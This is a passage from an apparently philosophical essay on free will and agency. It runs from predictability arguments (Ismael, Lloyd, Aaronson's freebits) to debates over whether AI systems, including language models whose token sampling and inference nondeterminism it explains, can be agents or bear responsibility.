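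The result also creates a difficulty for accounts that put quantum effects inside deliberation. Suppose Kane's businesswoman is in a superposition of intending to help and intending to go to her meeting. She might then think of a third option, such as phoning the police, and would need a new model to assess it. Adlam and colleagues ask how she could make one while in a superposition. This problem does not arise if chance enters only after she has compared her options.

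### A machine that defies its forecast

Agents make predictions, and others try to predict them. The philosopher Jenann Ismael has used what she calls a counterpredictive device to show what is wrong with thinking that, if determinism is true, someone with enough knowledge could tell a person what she was about to do and she would be unable to do anything else.

Suppose a box has a red lamp, a green lamp and a slot for a forecast of which lamp it will light. If the forecast is "red", the box lights the green lamp, and if it is "green", the box lights the red one. Let $f$ be the forecast and $a$ the lamp the box lights, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The wiring ensures that $a = 1 - f$, but a correct forecast requires $a = f$. Neither value of $f$ satisfies both equations, so nobody can give the box a correct forecast, however much they know.

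Such a box is easy to build and can be fully deterministic. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws fix which lamp lights, partly by fixing which forecast goes into the slot, and they also fix that the forecast will be wrong. A predictor can work out exactly what the box would do after each forecast, and she can still know which lamp will light if she keeps her real prediction to herself. Even if every fact about the future is fixed, someone inside the world may not be able to announce each fact to the person or thing it concerns without changing the outcome.

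People can behave like the box. A woman who hears that she is about to make tea can make coffee out of spite. So determinism doesn't imply that people would be powerless to defy a prediction they had read. An incompatibilist can fairly answer that the past also determined her spite, and that nobody would say a box with two lamps has free will.

### Knowing a decision before making it

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) asks whether a decider could learn its decision faster than by going through the process of deciding. He treats a decider as a computer program that answers yes or no to a question, or never answers. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever finish. Lloyd infers that no method can always predict whether a decider will reach a decision, or what the decision will be.

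People rarely have unlimited time to decide, so Lloyd also considers deciders that must answer within $T$ steps, with silence counting as no. Give each decider a number, and let $f(d,k)$ be the answer that decider $d$ gives to question $k$. Suppose that some method could work out $f$ for every decider and question within $T$ steps. We could then build a contrary decider $g$, which uses the method to find $f(k,k)$ and gives the opposite answer. Lloyd treats $g$ as one of the deciders that answer in time, so the method must predict it too. When the question is $g$'s own number, $f(g,g)$ has to be $g$'s answer, but $g$ gives the opposite:

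$$g(g) = \text{not } f(g,g) = \text{not } g(g).$$

This is a contradiction, so any general method must sometimes take longer than $T$. In effect, $g$ is Ismael's box written as a program.

Lloyd thinks people feel free because, even in a deterministic world, a decider can't in general find out what she will decide except by going through a process at least as long as deciding. He says compatibilists can take this to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take it to explain an illusion. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses his proof of this limit in asking whether there is a sensible computational definition of being the source of one's acts.

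The proof shows only that no method can simulate every decision faster than the decision can be made, though Lloyd sometimes writes as if simulating a decision always took at least as much effort as making it. He admits that his wife always knew what he would order at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where for years he studied the menu at length before choosing the same plate of chile rellenos.

### Prediction as the real threat

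The proof also doesn't rule out one person predicting another. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) points out that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the person she predicts. She can keep that person from defying her forecast by sealing it in an envelope until the person has acted. Aaronson thinks a machine that reliably made such predictions would threaten freedom more than determinism does.

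Aaronson finds determinism too weak a claim to be worrying. Someone can always add hidden facts to the present state of the world until it fixes the future, or say that God has a book listing everything that will happen. If nobody could use these facts to predict anything, he doesn't see how they could threaten a free will worth discussing. This will not satisfy incompatibilists, because the Consequence Argument is about what the past and the laws entail, whether or not anyone can know them.

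Aaronson distinguishes two kinds of compatibilism. *Strong compatibilism* holds that a person could have free will even if an actual machine predicted all her choices and she could check the predictions afterwards. The machine may give probabilities, provided they are as accurate as those of quantum mechanics. *Weak compatibilism* holds only that a person could have free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws, where such a machine might be impossible. Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one.

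Ordinary predictability doesn't worry Aaronson. In one brain-imaging experiment, researchers predicted at least four seconds in advance which of two buttons people would press, but were right only about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that used the pattern of a user's earlier key presses to guess which of two keys they would press next, and it was regularly right about 70% of the time.

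His main argument against strong compatibilism is that a perfect predictor of Alice would amount to a second Alice. If a machine responded to everything exactly as she would, it would be hard to say why only one of them was really her. She could then travel to Mars by having her description sent there, and someone would have to decide what to do with the Alice left on Earth. These are serious puzzles about personal identity, but they don't show that Alice lacks control. A machine in another room doesn't change her reasons or how they affect what she does. Hobart thought it was no insult to predict that an honest man would leave £1,000 alone, and it is not clear why a more accurate prediction would be worse.

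### Quantum states left over from the early universe

Aaronson thinks that ordinary quantum chance would not make people free, since a radioactive atom is unpredictable too. He looks instead for *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which people have no agreed way to express in probabilities. For example, people would not agree on the probability that humans will contact aliens within 500 years, though most would agree on the probability that the last digit of a stock index will be even three weeks from now.

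Neven, Read and Rees (2021), in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, argue that complexity can produce Knightian uncertainty. They say that about 100 qubits, or two-level quantum systems, can behave in ways so complex that nobody can calculate even the probabilities of the outcomes, which leaves room for agency to select one. But the Born rule still assigns those probabilities, however hard they are to calculate. Aaronson sets aside such computational obstacles and looks for information that a predictor could not gather at all.

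Aaronson's conjecture relies on the no-cloning theorem. A predictor can't copy an unknown quantum state or learn everything about it by measuring it, and the measurement generally disturbs it. Usually she can get round this by studying the state's source. If photons arrive with an odd polarisation, she can trace them to a laser in the next room and examine the laser. But some qubits may have existed since the beginning of the universe without passing through anything large that she could have examined. Aaronson calls these *freebits*. If a photon carrying one struck a person's brain, it might shift a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell, make the cell fire and change a decision. No predictor could then give even the probabilities of what that person would do.

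On this view, the complete state of the early universe still fixes the later quantum state. Like Saunders and Loewer, Aaronson therefore denies that every detail of the past is fixed independently of what people do now. He thinks present choices may help determine microscopic facts about the past, but only facts that nothing could have recorded without the risk of disturbing them. He claims only that the conjecture is no crazier than the alternatives and that scientists could refute it, for instance by showing that every qubit reaching us has passed through something a predictor could have examined.

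### Objections to the conjecture

It is unclear whether freebits exist. Aaronson's best candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. But these photons date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so he would have to explain how a qubit survived the hot early universe before then. It would also be strange if people lost their freedom in a deep mine, where the radiation can't reach them. Aaronson concedes that these photons can't be the only freebits. The physicist Victor Stenger argued that the extreme heat of the Big Bang left the initial state essentially random. Aaronson replies that something must be wrong with this argument, because the universe must have begun in a highly ordered state for disorder to have increased ever since.

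Another objection is that the weather also magnifies tiny disturbances, and nobody thinks the weather is free. Aaronson answers that a butterfly probably makes almost no difference to the *probability* of a storm, because countless other disturbances outweigh its effect, whereas a single nerve cell might make a lasting difference to someone's life. Whether brains differ from the weather in this way is a question for neuroscience.

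Aaronson takes the gerbil objection most seriously. It involves a deterministic computer program that can pass for a human in conversation. When the program rates two options about equally, it breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. These movements are assumed to be subject to Knightian uncertainty. On Aaronson's view, the program has a capacity for freedom while the gerbil is connected and loses it if someone unplugs the box. That seems absurd, since the gerbil only scurries about.

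He replies that the gerbil is easy to detach, while the source of uncertainty in a brain may be impossible to separate from the thinking. If so, nobody could copy the thinking without the noise. This is a good reason to think a person might be impossible to copy, but it doesn't explain how the noise makes her freer.

Work by Adlam and colleagues makes this harder to explain. To compare her options, a person needs information that her brain can copy, and nothing can copy the unknown state of a freebit. A freebit could tip her decision, but it could not be part of the model she uses to weigh her reasons. Freebits might therefore hide her choices from a predictor without giving her more control over them.

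## Whether AI systems can be agents

Digital computers copy information all the time, so they easily provide the records that an agent needs. People usually doubt that machines are agents because a computer follows a deterministic program, waits for instructions, and presumably feels nothing. List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that none of these facts rules out free will in an AI system. If he is right, they don't rule out agency either, because free will requires agency.

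He uses the same three conditions for machines as for people:

- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

The first condition, perhaps together with the third, is close to agency in the minimal sense, so a machine could lack free will by List's standard and still be an agent.

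List judges whether a system meets the conditions by asking what best explains its behaviour. Daniel Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict a great deal of its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that a system meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but is not what being able to drive consists in.

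Language models are programs that compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the evidence on whether they have beliefs is mixed. A model may answer the same question inconsistently when the wording changes, and critics have called such models "stochastic parrots". List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that representing the world accurately helps in predicting text, so a model trained only to predict text might learn to do it. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. Whether a given model has stable beliefs is largely an empirical question.

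A system passes the test for causal control if its goals sometimes explain its behavior better than its circuits do. Suppose changing a delivery robot's destination reliably changes its route, but moving the record of the destination to a different memory chip does not. In that case the destination, rather than the chip that stores it, makes the difference to the route.

### Why the chess computer fails

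A chess computer considers the moves that the rules allow and plays the one with the highest score. That sounds like choosing. But we can also describe the computer as a device that follows a fixed rule from each position to the next. If $v(s,m)$ is the score for making move $m$ in position $s$, the computer plays

$$m^*(s) = \arg\max_m v(s,m),$$

which is a function from positions to moves. List thinks this description explains the computer's play equally well without mentioning choice, and he proposes that we attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent is clearly superior as an explanation. The chess computer fails this test, as does a thermostat that "believes" the room is cold. Human beings pass because we often can't explain what they do in any other way. An AI system would also pass if it were so complex that explanations without beliefs and goals were practically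 impossible.

This verdict on the chess computer is open to doubt. Nobody could write out the best move for every position, so in practice the rule has to mention the score, and List acknowledges in a footnote that this may bring back the language of choice. He could instead support the verdict by arguing that if the computer's beliefs are about the position on the board and its goals are in the scoring rule, they completely determine its move, so it has no alternatives even at the level of agents.

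The test is also stricter than minimal agency requires. A chess computer represents the board and makes moves that lead towards checkmate, so it seems to have as good a claim to agency as the spider does. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways, a definition meant to cover artificial agents. A program that looks several moves ahead appears to satisfy it. List's test fits free will better, since free will plausibly requires more than minimal agency.

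Practical difficulty alone can't make something an agent. The weather is too complex to predict in detail, but nobody thinks it chooses. A goal-based explanation also has to work well. Even then, a scientist might find a simple mechanical explanation of a system that had passed the test. List could consistently say that the system had never been an agent, because he treats the goal-based explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition.

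### Prompts, feelings and blame

List answers the objection from determinism with his idea of agential possibility. The state of a computer's circuits may determine what it does next even if the coarser description of its beliefs and goals does not. He also denies that free will requires unpredictability. He prefers non-alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

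Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them an instruction or a question. Sven Nyholm concludes that we should regard what they do as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage the machine's part. List replies that a system can be an agent while it is working and dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody listed in advance. Some AI agents now work for many hours on a single instruction, so the objection is weaker than it was when language models only answered one question at a time.

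On this view, free will does not require consciousness, because all three conditions concern what a system can do, not what it is like to be that system. Moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think in moral terms. List suggests that great apes have free will but largely lack this ability. He also says that free will belongs to the whole system the computer runs, not to the computer itself, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain.

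### A Minecraft player and an imagined drone

The philosopher Frank Martela goes further and claims that current AI agents meet List's conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes the two cases in his 2025 study. One is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. It uses a language model to set itself tasks and write programs that carry them out. The other is "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft.

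Martela argues that we can understand and predict both agents only by assuming that they have free will. If Voyager gathers wood because it plans to make a tool, it has a goal, it could have set itself a different task, and its plan explains what it does. The drone would similarly have a target, more than one way to reach it, and an intention that guided its flight. ZME Science reports that Martela thinks alternatives require internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give the agent several real options, but don't require an escape from causality. To have control, the agent must act from its own states and not from chance or outside force.

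Voyager is better evidence than the imaginary drone, because Martela could give the drone whatever abilities he liked. Predicting what Voyager will do next requires knowing its goal and its plan, but it may not require supposing that Voyager could have done something else. The same doubt arose with List's example of the taxi drivers. The case for goals and control is therefore stronger than the case for open alternatives.

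Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, as distinct from "physical" free will. List rejects the distinction because it suggests that the functional kind is second-rate, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

### Keshet's argument

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not the kind of agents that can bear responsibility. His argument covers systems that generate text piece by piece, including those that also process images or write out their reasoning. Almost all of these systems use a type of neural network called a transformer.

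1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

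Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment he can answer for. List can accept this, since he also thinks that responsibility requires more than free will.

The second premise relies on a distinction between two ways of being about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought has a meaning for her. Keshet calls this second kind of aboutness intrinsic. List could ask what it involves beyond the thought's role in guiding her actions. Keshet replies that playing the right role is not enough, but he doesn't say what else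 is needed or whether the missing element is physical.

The third premise defines free will as acting for reasons and owning one's acts, so Keshet does not base his case on determinism. List would call this moral agency and keep "free will" for the more basic capacity that apes may share. Much of their disagreement up to this point is therefore about words.

They disagree in substance about the fourth premise. Keshet argues that a model learns only which pieces of text tend to follow which, and never connects them with the things they describe. He adds that models which also process images still rely too much on text and often describe things that aren't there. He says that when a model generates several chains of reasoning and selects one, it selects by likelihood, consistency or an external score, and does not recognise anything as a reason. His strongest example is a model that outputs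 the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later generates a justification for breaking them, without treating either answer as binding.

List can reply that the first part of this case describes the system at too low a level. A description of a brain as cells exchanging electrical signals doesn't mention reasons either. To show that a model has no reasons, Keshet would have to show that reasons explain its behaviour no better than a description of its calculations does. His account of training is also incomplete. He says models produce no samples of their own during training, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the training process rewards the successful ones. Training can therefore reward success at a task as well as resemblance to human writing, though this doesn't give the model commitments.

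The example of the promises is harder to answer. If a system's apparent beliefs change with every conversation, it has no stable beliefs and fails List's first condition as well as Keshet's. This may happen more often in some systems than in others. But if someone showed a model its two answers and it wrote a sensible reconciliation, Keshet would presumably call that simulated reasoning too. No behaviour could then count against his view, so the example of the promises can't support it.

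Keshet is right that picking an answer at random is not choosing one, and List would agree, because he requires that an agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. But this doesn't show that a system whose program includes a random step never chooses. The argument also doesn't rule out agency in the minimal sense, which a spider has without making commitments.

### Where the goals come from

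*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, accepts List's three conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. The critics distinguish three levels. A system has *functional autonomy* if it can pursue fixed goals flexibly without people directing it in real time. It has *strong free will* if it can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which they think requires conscious feeling. *Moral responsibility* also requires sensitivity to norms. They place every current AI system, including self-driving cars and the most advanced language models, at the first level.

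The critics' main objection is Kane's, that free agents must originate some of their own purposes. A goal that a developer puts into a system did not originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. This is true, but human beings also get their first goals from heredity and upbringing. Their better point is that people can come to reject what they were taught to want. A system that can't do this lacks something important, though it can still act.

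The critics also accuse List of treating beliefs and goals as convenient summaries that cause nothing. This misrepresents him, since his third condition requires them to be causes. The critics worry that calling AI systems free would let developers escape blame by saying that the system decided, but List's definition doesn't support that excuse because it separates free will from responsibility. Their term "functional autonomy" means something close to what most people would call agency, so they are mainly arguing for reserving the term "free will" for something more.

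### Whether a program can cause anything

A more radical objection comes from integrated information theory, according to which a conscious system is one whose parts affect each other as a single whole. A quantity written $\varphi$ measures how much would be lost by dividing the system. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) hold that only such wholes exist in their own right and can properly be causes. On their view, everything else, such as a rock or a car, exists only relative to a conscious observer.

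Tononi and colleagues compare a small system of four logic gates with a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it and behaves in the same way. The four gates form a single whole with $\varphi > 0$, but the computer as a whole has $\varphi = 0$, although small parts of it, such as its memory registers, have positive values. On this view, the only things in the computer that exist and cause anything are small pieces of hardware, never the program or the system it simulates. The same would be true of a computer that simulated a human brain perfectly. They set aside quantum computers and computers whose circuits fully imitate the structure of a brain.

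List's usual defence is that we can't explain an intelligent robot by its transistors. Tononi and colleagues agree that the explanation has to mention the program, but they deny that a good explanation or prediction always identifies a cause. When two separate rows of dominoes fall at the same time, the fall of a domino in one row predicts what will happen in both, but it causes only the next domino in its own row to fall.

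The dominoes show that prediction is not causation, but they don't count against List, because his test for causes gives the right result. Stopping one row would not stop the other, so the first row makes no difference to the second and, by his test, does not cause it. Changing a robot's goal does change what the robot does, so the goal passes the test. Tononi and colleagues could answer that the goal is a cause only in a looser sense, which they allow people to keep using, as when we say a rolling rock wrecked a parked car. Anyone who thinks agency requires only this looser kind of causation can therefore accept their theory and still call the robot an agent.

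They also hold that free will requires a high degree of determinism, because reasons have to cause decisions. However, their theory needs some indeterminism in the smallest units of nature, so they do not claim that a world with free agents must be deterministic throughout.

### How a language model picks its next word

A language model gives a score to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the model converts the scores into probabilities by

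$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1.

In *greedy decoding* (temperature zero), the system always takes the token with the highest score. In *sampling*, it draws a token according to the probabilities, sometimes after excluding the least likely ones. Either way, it adds the token to the text and repeats.

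The draws are usually pseudo-random, meaning that a deterministic rule produces numbers that look random. A toy rule might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, called the *seed*, it gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. Dividing each by 16 gives about 0.38, 0.06, 0.50 and 0.69. If the system takes the first token for numbers below 0.67 and the second for numbers from 0.67 to 0.91, it takes the first token three times and then the second. Anyone who starts again from 7 gets the same numbers. Real generators use better rules but work on the same principle.

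An AI system could also get its random numbers from a physical source such as radioactive decay. Whether the decay happens by objective chance depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right.

### Running the same moment a thousand times

Van Inwagen's replay argument relies on God to return Alice to exactly the state she was in before her choice, because nobody else could. Engineers can do this with a language model by saving and restoring its parameters, the text so far and the state of the random number generator. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a seed with each request, so that even sampled answers can be reproduced. If the engineers restore everything except the seed, the answers vary, but only because of a number they could look up. The probabilities are therefore epistemic, as they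 would be in a pilot-wave world.

In practice, a language model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

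The cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on its order:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first sum, the computer loses the 0.1 because the number it is added to is so large. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. This changes the scores very slightly, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. When the researchers made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The variation had looked like chance only because it depended on how busy the server was, which a single user can't see.

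One different token can change everything after it, as a small change in direction does on the billiard table with the round obstacle. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the processors also affect the output. It also reports that in models that write out their reasoning, small rounding differences near the start can lead to different lines of thought and so affect accuracy. Whether this threatens the system's control depends on what varies. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true and answer the question. But a rounding error that turned a right answer into a wrong one would make the system's behaviour depend less reliably on its goal.

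Researchers can also use reruns to test whether an AI system has alternatives in List's sense. Suppose they keep an agent's beliefs and goals fixed and change only the seed, and the agent sometimes books a train and sometimes a flight. Both bookings were then agentially possible, even though the program and the seed determined each one. With greedy decoding, researchers could instead change details of the wording that don't affect the agent's beliefs or goals, but it is hard to know which details those are. If a change in wording also changed the agent's beliefs, the result wouldn't show whether the agent had alternatives.

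The same features make AI systems easy to copy and predict, and Aaronson thinks a person's freedom may depend on being hard to copy and predict.

### Three machines and four verdicts

The table applies the main positions on determinism and agency to three versions of an AI system, assuming the system has goals.

| Position | Greedy decoding, fully repeatable | Sampling with a pseudo-random seed | Sampling with a physical source of chance |
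|---|---|---|---|
| Hobart | its acts are its own if its goals determine them | its own, except so far as the seed decides | its own, except so far as chance decides |
| Steward | not an agent | not an agent | the future is open, but the system must also be what settles it |
| List | free if explaining it as a choosing agent is clearly superior | the same | the same |
| Sceptics (Strawson, Pereboom) | may act, but deserves no blame | the same | the same |

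Hobart's case shows why it matters what determines an action. A pseudo-random seed fixes the output as firmly as a goal does, but it is not part of the system's goals. If the seed made the system betray a user it was trying to help, the betrayal would be no more the system's own than if an atom had caused it. Random numbers that only choose between two equally good phrases do not cause this problem.

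For Steward, replacing the pseudo-random generator with a radioactive source would remove an obstacle to agency, even if nobody could detect a change in the system's behavior. She need not conclude that the replacement makes the system an agent, because the system would still need a power to settle what it does. But it is hard to see why the replacement should matter, since it changes neither the system's goals nor how it pursues them. If our world is deterministic, the replacement would not even remove the obstacle, because earlier conditions would determine the source's output just as the seed determines the generator's.

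The sceptics treat all three versions alike, since a random number generator would give the system no more of the control that desert requires.

### Whether training is like making Ernie

Developers who train a system to behave in certain ways seem similar to Diana, who assembled Ernie's zygote so that he would one day perform a certain act. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Mäkelä and Hakli, 2016) uses Mele's account of autonomy to argue that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would not be responsible, because its history as an engineered product would undermine its autonomy. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the argument and discusses whether people and robots could form a responsible group together.

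Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do, while developers adjust an AI system's parameters until it performs well and can't foresee most of what it will do later. But developers can still test the system, retrain it and add instructions, whereas Diana never interfered again after creating Ernie. In this respect the system is more like Professor Plum, whose programming or upbringing made him selfish.

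Design itself seems to matter no more here than it did when lightning replaced Diana. If a faulty disk happened to produce the same parameters as a developer's training, the accident would hardly make the system responsible. The zygote argument doesn't distinguish AI systems from human beings. If it is sound, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible, human or machine, and if it isn't, being designed is no excuse by itself.

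Other facts about training may separate AI systems from Ernie. In Mele's story, Ernie was able to give up any of the values that move him. Most AI systems do not change their parameters while they work, so they may have no way to give up what training made them pursue, although instructions can redirect them for a particular task. If so, they lack an ability that Ernie has, but they would lack it however they came about.

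The developers of an AI system could be to blame for what it does whether or not the system is an agent, and even if it were partly to blame itself. Similarly, someone who trains a dog to attack strangers is to blame when it bites, although the dog is an agent. Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, which seems to assume that one must give it up for the other to have it.

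### When people say that a robot is free

List separates free will from consciousness, but most people seem to connect them. In 2015, Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Some participants read that the robots feel pain and emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things. Participants tended to say that Sal was free and deserved blame or praise only if they thought he was conscious.

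Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019), in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, tried to find out which part of consciousness matters for free will, and suspected it was emotion. They argue that a choice can matter to someone only if she can feel satisfied or disappointed by how it turns out, and that for moral choices she must be able to feel emotions such as guilt, pride and gratitude. A robot might reason and evaluate its options without caring about any of them. Dennett took the opposite view, that a creature able to evaluate itself and respond to reasons would have what freedom depends on, conscious or not.

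In their first study, Nahmias and colleagues analysed answers from 324 students at Georgia State University. Some read about robots that behave like humans because they learn from experience, others about robots programmed with all the necessary knowledge from the start, and a control group about human beings. Most participants seemed to assume that robots are neither conscious nor free. When judging whether an agent was free and responsible, they appeared to care more about its capacity for emotion than its capacity for sensation or even reasoning. Nahmias and colleagues call these findings initial and say they need further research.

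The participants were students with an average age of about 20, and their judgements can't show what free will requires. But the studies suggest that List uses "free will" more broadly than people ordinarily do. This difference matters less for agency, because people can deny that a robot is free without denying that it does things. In Shepherd's story, for example, the version of Sal who feels nothing still finds a wallet and steals it.
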